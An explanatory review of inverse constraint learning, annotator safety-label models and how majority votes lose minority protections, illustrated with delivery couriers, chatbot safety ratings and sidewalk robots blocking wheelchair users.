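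Finally, the program trains a policy for each type to earn as much reward as that type's constraint allows. Each policy also earns reward for behavior that is typical of its own type and unlike the others', which keeps the policies distinct. The program then retrains the density estimator on the policies' behavior, sorts the demonstrations again, and repeats the cycle until the policies reproduce the demonstrations.

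### Grids, robots and cars

Qiao and colleagues tested MMICRL on 7-by-7 grids with four layouts. Agents of different types had the same start and goal but had to avoid different cells. Three layouts had two types of agent, and the fourth had three. Two methods that pooled the demonstrations recovered only one type of constraint in each layout. A third method sorted the demonstrations by single steps, and its agents often failed to reach the goal. MMICRL found a separate constraint for each type, and its agents reached the goal.

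The researchers also simulated four kinds of robot. Each kind came in two types, one moving forward and one backward, with opposite limits on where they could go. The pooled method in this comparison is MEICRL, the neural maximum entropy method. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each type broke its own limit.

| Simulated robot | MEICRL, type A | MEICRL, type B | MMICRL, type A | MMICRL, type B |
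|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% | 100% | 55% | 28% |
| Walker | 100% | 100% | 31% | 25% |

The effect of pooling is clearest in the Ant results, where one type always kept to its limit while the other broke its limit in two runs out of three. MMICRL eliminated the violations for Ant and Half-Cheetah but still failed often on Swimmer and Walker. The limits for those two robots were 0.01 and 0.1 units from the origin, compared with 3 units for the others, which may have left less room for error. The averages come from three training runs per method, and results vary a good deal where the average is not 0 or 100 percent.

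Sorting the demonstrators well was not enough to prevent violations either. The researchers first tried a simpler way of keeping the policies distinct, which rewarded each policy directly for trajectories that the density estimator attributed to its type. With that version, both types of Half-Cheetah broke their limits in about a third of runs.

When the researchers deliberately mislabeled a random 20 percent of the demonstrations in the first round, the method corrected the errors in later rounds and overall performance hardly suffered. Allowing for three types of demonstrator when there were only two also did no harm. But when there were three types and the program allowed for only two, it got one type's constraint wrong, and repeating the experiment did not help. A small group of demonstrators is probably the most likely to be merged into a larger one in this way, because merging it reduces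 the model's accuracy only slightly.

A last test used features from recordings of German highway traffic. One type of car kept at least 20 meters from others, and another kept at least 40. The learned policies kept the first type more than 20 meters away and the second mostly more than 40. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Different preferences under one constraint

MOCI, the method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, groups demonstrators into types by their preferences but infers one set of constraints for all of them. For each trajectory, it estimates the probability that the trajectory came from each type. It uses these probabilities to update how common each type is and how much each type values features such as grass or rocks. It then searches the states that no demonstrator visited for prohibitions that make the demonstrations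 of all types together more probable.

In the main experiment, MOCI received 20 unlabeled trajectories on a 6-by-6 grid. Ten came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. MOCI learned both preferences and correctly forbade the water. It also forbade several dry squares that neither expert had crossed.

Sorting the experts into two types did little to improve the constraints that MOCI learned. Over 50 repetitions, allowing for two types instead of one raised the share of forbidden squares that MOCI found from 93.5 to 95.5 percent and lowered the share of permissible squares it wrongly forbade from 2.2 to 2.1 percent. Both differences were much smaller than the variation between repetitions.

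Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, also assume shared constraints, but their method does not need to know or learn what the demonstrators want. It accepts every demonstrated policy as safe, along with every mixture of those policies, because if two policies both keep their average cost under a limit, any mixture of them does too. It rejects every other policy, because without further assumptions that policy might be unsafe.

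It is sensible to assume that all demonstrators share constraints such as avoiding walls and water. The MOCI paper proposes using its method in cancer treatment, where patients might share limits on toxicity but disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. The assumption fails for a protection that only some demonstrators observe. If one careless courier stops on the ramp even once, MOCI removes the ramp from its list of candidate constraints. The method of Lindner and colleagues would accept any rate of ramp stops between the careful couriers' zero and the careless couriers' two-thirds, so the least careful demonstrators would set the robot's limit.

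MOCI might still detect that ten couriers behave differently. It would model them as disliking ramps, whereas MMICRL would model ramps as prohibited for them. Each method rules out the other explanation by assumption. The difference matters because a high enough reward outweighs a dislike but not a prohibition.

Recordings from more varied buildings could help show whether a courier merely dislikes ramps or considers them off limits. If the nearest bay were three blocks away, a courier who disliked ramps might use one, while a courier who considered them off limits would keep walking. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for rewards. Observing two experts who share a reward function can identify it up to an added constant, if their environments differ enough in the right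 ways. The proof does not cover experts who have different constraints. It supports watching careful couriers in many kinds of building, but the engineer must first identify those couriers by other means.

### How many stops identify a careful courier

Suppose the engineer knows that 10 percent of couriers are careful and never stop on the ramp, and that the rest stop there two times in three. All of them avoid the fire exit. A single stop on the ramp shows that a courier is careless. If a courier has made n stops, all in the bay, the probability that this is a careful courier is

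P(careful | n bay stops) = 0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ]

After one stop in the bay, the probability is only 25 percent, because careless couriers use the bay too and there are many more of them. The probability rises to 75 percent after three stops and 96 percent after five.

The invented record has only one stop per courier, which is too little evidence to sort them reliably. With the correct 10 percent prior that a courier is careful, each of the forty couriers who stopped in the bay is still more likely to be careless. A program that assigns each courier to the most probable type would therefore classify all 100 as careless. With equal priors, as in MMICRL, one stop in the bay makes a courier 75 percent likely to be careful. The program would then classify all forty as careful, although thirty of them are careless.

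The resulting constraints would still look convincing. The learner would infer that the group of forty were not allowed to stop on the ramp, because none of them did. But it would also infer that the other sixty couriers were not allowed to use a marked parking bay, because none of them stopped there. Under the original algorithm, this second constraint brings a gain of ln(6/4), or 0.41, well above the usual threshold of 0.1. And if all 100 couriers had been careless, a program set to find two types could have split them in the same way and inferred a rule protecting the ramp that none of them followed.

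Repeated stops by the same courier can help check whether there is more than one type. If each courier in the mixed group made three stops, about 13 percent of the couriers would use the bay every time. If they were all of one type and used the bay 40 percent of the time, only about 6 percent would. But the engineer has to know which stops belong to the same courier. MMICRL sorts trajectories rather than people, so if each stop is a separate trajectory, it will treat one courier's stops as if different couriers had made them.

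Smaller groups require more evidence per person:

| Share of careful couriers | Confidence after one bay stop | After three | After five | Bay stops needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 75% | 96% | 5 |
| 1% | 3% | 21% | 71% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 20% | 9 |

Making the group ten times smaller requires only about two more stops per courier. These figures assume that the engineer already knows how each type behaves, but a learner has to estimate that from the same recordings. If only 1 percent of couriers are careful, a sample of 100 may include none. Lapses also make the types harder to tell apart. If careful couriers stop on the ramp 5 percent of the time and make up 10 percent of the total, a courier with four bay stops and one ramp stop is only 35 percent likely to be careful.

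### Why more couriers may not help

Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, study the limits of such sorting in a simpler setting, where each type moves between states at random according to its own fixed probabilities. For long trajectories, the difficulty of telling two types apart depends on

D = Σ π(s) × KL(s)

where π(s) is how often the first type visits state s, and KL(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the two types do next from there. With more than two types, the pair with the smallest D sets the difficulty. A state contributes little if both types behave similarly in it or if they seldom visit it.

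They prove that even a very good method cannot make the share of misclassified trajectories fall faster than roughly e^(−2HD), where H is the length of each trajectory. Their algorithm first groups the trajectories roughly, estimates how each group behaves, and then moves each trajectory to the group that fits it best. Its errors also fall exponentially with length, though more slowly. More trajectories help it estimate how each group behaves but add no evidence about which group a particular short trajectory came from. The guarantee also requires longer trajectories when the smallest group is a smaller share of the total.

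At a building with a ramp, the divergence between careful and careless couriers is ln 3, or 1.10. This equals the gain from forbidding the ramp once the exit is off limits, because both measure how surprising the careful couriers' behavior would be if they had no such rule. If only one stop in a hundred is at a building with a ramp, the average divergence per stop falls to 0.011, and the engineer would need about 500 stops from each courier, instead of five, to reach 96 percent confidence. When a protection applies only in rare situations, both the protection and the people who observe it are therefore hard to find.

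Once the groups are known, demonstrations from related tasks can partly make up for having few demonstrations of a new one. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) learn a general starting point for rewards and constraints from many related tasks, then adjust it to a new task. They trained their method on 50 drone flights with different destinations and obstacles, and gave it one demonstration of each of ten new flights. The drone reached its destination without a collision 96 percent of the time and collided 2 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent and 16 percent for a method that learned from the single demonstration alone.

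But Liu and Zhu's bound on the error gets looser as the new task differs more from the earlier ones, measured by how often the experts visit each state and take each action. A minority that behaves much like everyone else could benefit a great deal, while one with unusual needs has the weakest guarantee, even though it may have the fewest recordings.

The engineer could often ask the couriers whether they keep ramps clear, or record which company trained them. Their answers might not match what they do, but even an imperfect label could be as informative as several recorded stops.

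### Whose constraint should the robot follow?

Suppose the learner sorts the couriers perfectly and infers that ninety avoid only the fire exit and ten avoid both the exit and the ramp. This improves on the pooled result, which omitted the ramp constraint. But each set of constraints correctly describes the group it came from, and the robot can follow only one set at a time.

For some constraints, it is easy to choose which group's constraint a new system should follow. Qiao and colleagues motivate their method with trucks and cars, which need to keep different distances. If trucks keep farther back because they take longer to stop, a self-driving truck should follow the trucks' constraint. The type describes what the vehicle can safely do, so the engineer only has to identify the new vehicle's type.

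That question doesn't help with the ramp, because a delivery robot resembles both types of courier, and a wheelchair user needs the ramp whichever type the robot belongs to. MMICRL trains a separate policy to obey each type's constraint, so its policy for the careless type would wait on the ramp by design. That policy would also look better to a developer who compared rewards, because its nominal reward averages about 1.16 per stop, compared with 0.69 for the careful policy.

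Adding wheelchair users to the demonstrators would not solve the problem either, because a constraint learned for one type of demonstrator describes only what that type avoids doing. Wheelchair users need a constraint on what other people do.

The robot could follow the most restrictive group, but that group's reasons may not apply to the robot. The ten couriers might keep off the ramp out of consideration for wheelchair users. Their employer might have been fined for blocking a ramp. Or they might all push carts that roll away on a slope, in which case their constraint protects the parcels and a robot with good brakes doesn't need it. The couriers would stop in the bay in all three cases, so their demonstrations don't reveal the reason. A developer can adopt a general rule for combining the groups' constraints, but it will treat protecting parcels the same as protecting wheelchair users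 unless someone finds out why the couriers keep off the ramp and decides whether that reason also applies to the robot.

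## Safety rules learned from annotators and what a majority vote removes

A delivery robot cannot learn where to wait from a wheelchair user's route, but the user can look at a picture of a robot parked on a ramp and call it unacceptable. Developers of language models already collect judgments of this kind. They pay people, called annotators or raters, to label chatbot conversations safe or unsafe, and they train and test their models on the labels.

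*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Annotator Policy Model, which learns rules from such labels. Like inverse constraint learning, it produces a list of prohibitions that nobody wrote down, but it learns from people's judgments of someone else's conduct rather than from their own actions. It therefore needs no nominal reward or temptation, since raters can condemn something they would never have wanted to do. The rules apply to the chatbot, and the raters can include people it might harm. On the other hand, labelling takes little effort, whereas a courier who keeps a ramp clear may have to walk farther.

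Without a direct test of inverse constraint learning, this study of labels is the closest evidence on how a minority's protections get lost.

### Rules that can only add reasons for concern

The method starts with a vocabulary of concepts. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, lists the words and phrases in each text that are relevant to its safety. A program then removes near-duplicates and groups related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and chatbot answers, this produced 483 concepts. A further step marks the concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The marks are meant to record only facts, such as whether a text mentions a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful. Differences between two raters' models should therefore come from the raters' judgments.

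For each rater, the program fits one of two simple models. One gives every concept a weight of zero or more and calls a text unsafe if the weights of its concepts add up to enough. The other is a list of rules, such as these three from a longer list that it learned when GPT-4o acted as the rater:

unsafe if (weaponry) or (explosives) or (substances and drug consumption methods)

Oesterling and colleagues count a text as safe if it matches no rule, because it is easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that could make it safe. As a result, once a text matches a rule, nothing else in it can make it safe. An exception to a rule about weaponry has to be an extra condition in the rule, such as "weaponry and the chatbot complies".

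### Testing the method on artificial raters

The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as raters, before applying it to people. On held-out texts, the simple models reproduced 71 to 83 percent of these raters' labels for BeaverTails and 74 to 80 percent for a second dataset. The rule lists were worse at identifying the texts that the raters had called unsafe, catching 47 to 78 percent of them in BeaverTails and 48 to 62 percent in the second dataset.

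Oesterling and colleagues also created two raters with known blind spots by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. "Alice" treated weapons as safe, and "Bob" treated drugs as safe. The method had access only to their labels, yet Alice's model did not rely on concepts about weapons and Bob's did not rely on concepts about drugs. Every concept found only in Alice's model concerned drugs, and every concept found only in Bob's concerned weapons.

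This shows that the method can recover a real difference, but the test was easy. Weaponry alone appeared in about 13 percent of the texts, and Alice and Bob had explicit instructions. A view that matters in only five of 350 conversations, held by people who sometimes misread the task, would be much harder to recover.

A further test checked whether the concepts influenced the labels. GPT-4o edited texts that a rater had called unsafe, changing as little as possible to remove the concepts behind the model's prediction. In one case, instructions for shipping a bomb became instructions for shipping a gift. The rater's new label matched the prediction for most of the edited texts. But some edits were poor and only added a note that the text was fictional.

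### 350 conversations and 123 raters

The human labels come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which was built to study disagreement about safety. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each judged every conversation, producing 43,050 annotations. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per item.

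The raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and the promotion of products or celebrities. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall label was "unsafe", so the label covers anything from dangerous advice to a brand endorsement.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60 percent were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure. With so few unsafe ratings, a majority vote tends to label conversations safe. Safety experts had also labeled each conversation. In 30 percent of them (about 105), the experts chose unsafe and the majority of raters chose safe. The reverse happened in only 4 percent. The experts were not necessarily right, but the vote clearly overrode more than the objections of small groups.

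Oesterling and colleagues described these conversations using 54 concepts, some of which covered what the user or the chatbot was doing. They compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels and found that raters disagreed for different reasons. Some had misunderstood the task and rated a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even though the chatbot had replied safely. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting, or to ask friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The instructions were unclear about those cases. A minority label can therefore reflect a mistake or an unclear instruction as well as a different view of harm.

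### What the vote left out

The researchers then grouped the raters by gender, age, education, and race or ethnicity. For each group, they took the majority vote among its members and trained a model on the results. Comparing two groups' models shows which rules are unique to each group.

Millennials had a rule that older raters lacked, which applied when a conversation contained false claims and the chatbot was kind but changed the subject. In one matching conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Another rule separated college-educated raters from those with a high school education or less. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which the college-educated group considered unsafe.

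To measure how far such rules explain the disagreements between group A and group B, Oesterling and colleagues define the unique rule contribution:

URC(A, B) = (conversations A calls unsafe and B calls safe that match a rule unique to A and no shared rule) / (all conversations A calls unsafe and B calls safe)

If A objects to 20 conversations that B accepts, and A's unique rules alone account for eight of them, the value is 0.4. The researchers conclude that groups' unique rules consistently predict their unique objections, with some exceptions. For example, White raters' unique rules often just gave another description of conversations that other groups also considered unsafe.

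The measure counts how many of the disagreements the rules cover, but not how often the same rules also match conversations that both groups call safe, so a very broad rule could score well. A rule with four conditions that fits a single conversation would also raise the score, and the paper describes no separate set of conversations on which to test it. A comparison with the score for randomly formed groups would help.

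Most demographic groups had rules that marked some conversations as unsafe even though the overall majority had called them safe. A chatbot trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected.

The unique rules explained less of the disagreement for Gen Z, college-educated, female and White raters. Oesterling and colleagues suggest this is because these groups are the majority in their categories, which would bring their rules closer to the overall vote. That is plausible for Gen Z, which had 56 of the 123 raters. But there were 62 women and 61 men, and 30 White raters and 29 Black raters, so group size can hardly explain the results for gender or race.

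Careless rating may be part of the explanation. The 43,050 annotations include those of the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues judged unreliable and removed. Subtracting one of the team's two published breakdowns from the other shows that 14 of the 19 were men. The removed raters therefore supplied nearly a quarter of the men's labels, compared with 8 percent of the women's.

### Putting the missing rules back

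Because every rule can only add a reason to call something unsafe, rules from different groups are easy to combine. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's list:

unsafe if (any majority rule matches) or (any added group rule matches)

Adding a rule cannot cancel an existing prohibition, and a group does not have to win a vote to have its rule included, though the combined list may also forbid more harmless actions. The researchers have not yet tested the proposal in a working system. They write that it would account for everything that any group flags as harmful, but this is too strong, because the added rules would restore only the objections that the models had learned.

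The majority vote within each group can also repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. If 12 of the 22 Latine raters in the data object to a conversation, the group's label is unsafe, and a rule learned from it could prevail over the other 111 raters. But if 40 percent of every group object, about 49 people, no group's label changes and no model learns the rule. The proposal helps people whose views are concentrated in a category that the researchers recorded. Disability was not one of the categories, so disabled raters could not form a group.

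Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) show in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that such subgroups can matter. They analyzed these 350 conversations together with 990 others, using labels from 252 raters in the United States and India. Race or ethnicity alone had no clear effect on most raters' labels, but it did have an effect in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The 350-conversation dataset has a single Asian category, so a majority vote within that category could hide both tendencies.

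The vocabulary also limits what a model can learn. Its 54 concepts include slurs and "target: a protected group", but none identifies which group. A model therefore cannot learn Black raters' objection to jokes about lynching without also applying it to other conversations with the same concepts. The couriers' data had the same gap when it did not record which places were ramps.

Oesterling and colleagues do not claim a causal link between identity and judgment, and they warn against using a group's rules to predict what any individual thinks. Their models identify what people disagree about but do not explain why.

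### How much the groups differ

Several recent studies find that demographic differences are small on average. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, most of them borderline. Features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Race or ethnicity was not selected as a useful predictor, although it slightly affected how strongly people reacted to prompts involving harm to children.

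A few unusually strict or lenient raters may also account for part of an apparent group difference. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) allowed for this in *Who and What?*, which analyzes offensive and hateful language. After this adjustment, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in the two datasets they analyzed in full. Some characteristics still mattered for particular kinds of text. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics only weakly predict the labels that Oesterling and colleagues used.

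A small average difference between groups can conceal a large disagreement about a few conversations. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Thirty-six percent of White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of Black raters. If two groups differed this much on five conversations in a hundred and agreed on the rest, their average difference would be less than two percentage points, and a protection that matters only in those five could be missed.

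One conversation is weak evidence by itself. There were only 25 White and 23 Black raters, so chance alone could produce a gap this large in a few of the 350 conversations. But the history of lynching makes a real difference easy to believe here. If these rates hold, a developer who used a panel of three White raters would get a majority vote of unsafe about 30 percent of the time, and one who used three Black raters would get it about 78 percent of the time. A majority vote of the full pool preserved the objection, with 61 of 104 raters calling the conversation unsafe, because the researchers had recruited a diverse pool.

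Raters' disagreements about images are also concentrated in particular topics. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five raters judging pictures generated from written prompts. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items in the bias category that panels of other raters marked safe. Age made no large difference for explicit and violent images.

A group may want fewer prohibitions on speech about it than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from everyone else. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Adding a group's prohibitions could restore objections that outsiders miss, but it could not lift a ban on speech that the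 group considers harmless.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which is another way a group's judgments can be lost. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for when this substitution is justified. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the language model's label, and checks that agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. In simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups often passed, even though the smaller group disagreed.

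They then applied the test to the 350-conversation dataset. Four language models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool of raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups when each was tested separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters.

A failure means only that the test could not establish that the model was an acceptable replacement, and testing 13 groups gives a model many chances to fail. Still, all three models failed for the same group, Latine raters. Aroyo and colleagues had found that these raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. The test allows a smaller loss where people agree more, which may have made it hardest to pass for this group. The group may also have had the clearest shared view to lose. A developer who tested only against the whole pool would have found all three models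 acceptable.

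## Street robots and disabled pedestrians

A wheelchair user may encounter a delivery robot on the street even if they have never labeled a conversation or recorded a demonstration for training. The robot has to predict where people nearby will go, and researchers increasingly use recordings of pedestrians to teach robots to move among people. Even a robot with the right rule, such as never blocking anyone's path, could break it by predicting that a wheelchair user will move like someone on foot.

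### Predicting the wrong path

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue in *From Learning to Relearning* that if nobody with a movement impairment appears in the training data for a shopping mall's cleaning robot, the robot may wrongly predict the paths of slower walkers and get in their way.

Suppose a robot waiting to cross a corridor has learned from people who walk at 1.4 meters per second. It detects someone seven meters away, predicts that the person will pass in five seconds, and sets off after six. Someone moving at one meter per second takes seven seconds to arrive and finds the robot in the way. Measuring the person's speed would prevent this mistake, but the robot might still mispredict movements that were missing from its training data, such as a wheelchair user's detour around a cracked slab that other people step over.

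The proposed remedy relies on a log that the robot keeps after deployment. For each encounter, the log includes details such as the distance to the person, the accuracy of the robot's prediction and any collision. A clustering algorithm sorts similar encounters into groups. The program then calculates D(k, n), the strength of the association between group k and a protected characteristic n, such as mobility impairment. It responds when

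D(k, n) > u(n)

where u(n) is a threshold chosen for that characteristic. The response can be an alarm or a penalty that lowers the robot's reward, so that the robot learns to behave differently when it retrains.

Instead of testing this system, Hurtado and colleagues worked through three imagined cases: the cleaning robot, a guide robot in the same mall and a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital. These cases are not enough to support their conclusion that the framework can effectively reduce bias.

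They also don't specify how to measure the association, which could matter a great deal for a small group. Suppose a robot logs 10,000 encounters, 20 of them with wheelchair users. It blocks 10 of those 20 people and 200 of the other 9,980. It blocks wheelchair users at about 25 times the rate of everyone else, but they make up fewer than 5 percent of the people it blocks, and the correlation between using a wheelchair and getting blocked is only 0.15. A developer would notice the problem by comparing rates but miss it by looking for a group consisting mostly of wheelchair users.

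The program also has to know who uses a wheelchair. Hurtado and colleagues acknowledge that demographic information is rarely available, but suggest that unusual clusters could at least trigger an alarm for further analysis. A robot could also still block someone if doing so saved enough time, because the penalty is only part of the reward.

### What disabled people and robot builders asked for

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of whom used wheelchairs, and eight robotics practitioners, half from industry and half from universities. They then held four workshops that each paired a disabled person with a roboticist. The interviews and workshops took place by video call, and the disabled interviewees responded to pictures and videos of robots, so their answers are better evidence of what they feared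 than of how they would behave on a real street.

All 15 participants worried about running out of room on the sidewalk. Ten described what they might do if a robot didn't make way, such as backing up, taking another route or moving onto grass, where a wheelchair can sink. One wondered whether she could get back onto the sidewalk after leaving it. If the robot's log recorded only collisions and its own delays, many of these encounters would look like successes.

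All 15 also worried about competing with robots for curb cuts, the ramps between the sidewalk and the street. Han and colleagues cite Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who wrote in 2019 that a robot had stopped on a curb cut and blocked her way out of the road. The company briefly withdrew the robot from public use. Some people accused her of whining because no car had hit her. The hypothetical delivery robot that learned from couriers to wait on a ramp would create the same danger, but it isn't clear from this account why the real robot stopped there.

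Several of the requests and worries amount to prohibitions on the robot. The last column of this table describes what a learner could infer from recordings of people on foot.

| The robot must not... | Who raised it | What the recordings could show |
|---|---|---|
| occupy a curb cut that someone is approaching | All 15 disabled interviewees feared such conflicts; one practitioner wanted robots to replan | The rule, if the data mark curb cuts and the people approaching them |
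| stop in a wheelchair's path | Three disabled interviewees | Little, because people on foot can easily step aside for each other |
| come closer to people than a set distance | One practitioner | A distance, but perhaps too short for wheelchair users if the data don't distinguish them |
| stay on the sidewalk after someone tells it to leave | Four disabled interviewees | Almost nothing, because pedestrians rarely receive such an order |
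| add to a street that already has its maximum number of robots | One practitioner; 14 disabled interviewees reacted badly to a picture of several robots | Nothing, if the learner judges each trajectory separately |

These prohibitions can conflict. A wheeled robot ordered off the sidewalk may need to use the curb cut. A robot that stops to avoid hitting someone may block that person's path, and steering a manual wheelchair around it takes effort and precision.

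Disabled interviewees also asked for things the robot should do. Nine wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching, and some wanted a sign that the robot had recognized their wheelchair. Nine doubted that robots would navigate well around people whose mobility aids make them move differently, a concern similar to that of Hurtado and colleagues.

The practitioners helped explain why companies neglect such needs. One engineer said their company started with high-impact features that took little effort. If a company measures impact by the number of people affected, a feature that a few people badly need can rank below one that many people would slightly like. The learning threshold that excluded rarely encountered ramps had a similar effect. Another practitioner expected companies to hope that regulators would not shut them down after something went wrong.

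### A collision in West Hollywood

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. It then braked suddenly, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a republished Los Angeles Times article, reports the explanation from Serve Robotics, which built the robot. A system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead caused the robot to get in Chaney's way. The robot then detected a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state, while Chaney was accelerating to get past.

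Chaney also said the robot backed into him after the collision, according to ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). Serve expressed regret and promised improvements. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council.

The failure Serve describes resembles the one Hurtado and colleagues imagined, but Serve's explanation doesn't establish why the prediction was wrong. The company says it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around wheelchairs and other mobility devices. People on foot sometimes step to the same side several times when trying to pass each other, so the system might have failed with any pedestrian who tried to overtake. The sudden stop may have a different cause from the swerving, since engineers usually choose a fail-safe instead of having the robot learn it. Stopping suddenly is a sensible default around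 people who can halt within a step, but it puts an obstacle in the way of someone accelerating on a scooter, much as three of the interviewees had feared.

Serve employs a wheelchair user, Michele Lee, to work on accessibility. In the 2026 company article *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, Lee describes helping to develop and test features such as additional sounds and lights. These could meet the interviewees' request for warnings, but wheelchair users may still have to be the ones who move.

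West Hollywood already had rules for delivery robots. In 2020 it allowed three to operate in the daytime for three months, each with a human chaperone, and in 2021 it banned robots from substandard sidewalks (WEHOonline, 2024). In spring 2025, months before the collision, the city's Disabilities Advisory Board reviewed staff recommendations for a permanent program and appointed its chair to speak at a council meeting. After the collision, members of a city advisory board discussed the danger to disabled people, and the chair repeated earlier concerns about enforcement, according to city minutes.

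The West Hollywood council's December 1 agenda included operating agreements for robot companies and a new ordinance that would add a chapter on delivery robots to the municipal code (City of West Hollywood, 2025). The December 15 agenda listed the ordinance for adoption (City of West Hollywood, 2025). The collision may have influenced the ordinance, but the city was already working on permanent requirements before it happened.

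Other rules in the region also predate the collision. A 2023 Los Angeles ordinance authorized a pilot program with permits for operators (City of Los Angeles, 2025). The city's requirements cover sidewalk accessibility and fleet size, which were both concerns in the interview study, as well as data sharing and a link to the city's 311 system. Pennsylvania is more permissive. Han and colleagues note that state law defines delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh 500 pounds unloaded and travel at 12 miles per hour.

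### A crowd of robots in Chicago

On August 31, 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a group of delivery robots clogging the sidewalk. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that their operator, Coco, apologized for the inconvenience and said a deployment error had caused several robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station. The video went viral, and residents complained about sidewalk traffic jams, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

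The scene resembles the picture that 14 of the 15 disabled interviewees disliked, although a runner filmed it. According to Coco, the error was in how the company sent out its fleet. Each robot's route might have been acceptable if the others had not been there, so the incident is not evidence that any of them had learned the wrong constraint.

### Finding the cause of an obstruction

In March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered its panels. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*. Serve later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters. The crash shows how misleading a robot's visible behavior can be, since an observer might conclude that nobody had taught the robot to avoid walls.

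Two days after that crash, a Coco robot also hit a bus shelter. In the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares such robots to self-driving cars that meet situations their developers have not yet modeled. Developers may be excused for not anticipating some situations, but they can foresee that a sidewalk robot will meet people on mobility scooters, even if its recordings seldom include them.

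A person may also be steering the robot. The City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines these robots as devices whose movements a human operator actively controls. If such a robot blocked a ramp, the operator might have parked it there.

Companies' own records could help distinguish the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor records show that the robot failed to detect the person or mistook a wheelchair for something else |
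| Prediction | The robot detected the person but expected a different path from the one the person took |
| Mapping | The robot's map omits the ramp or puts it in the wrong place |
| Remote operation | The control log shows that a human operator stopped or steered the robot |
| Company policy | A written rule or dispatch order told the robot to wait or stop there |
| Missing constraint | The robot had correct information about the person and the place, but its planner treated blocking the way as acceptable |

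Engineers could investigate why a robot blocked a disabled pedestrian by replaying the incident in a simulator and correcting one error at a time. If the robot gives way once its prediction is corrected, the wrong prediction caused the problem. If it still blocks the person when its information is correct and no operator or company rule is responsible, its planner probably has no constraint against doing so or gives that constraint too little weight.

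If a street robot blocks ramps, its planner's designers may have left out a constraint against doing so. To attribute the omission to demonstrations, engineers would need to know that the robot learned its constraints from them. They could then retrain it with more recordings of people who keep ramps clear, change nothing else, and see whether the robot learns the constraint.

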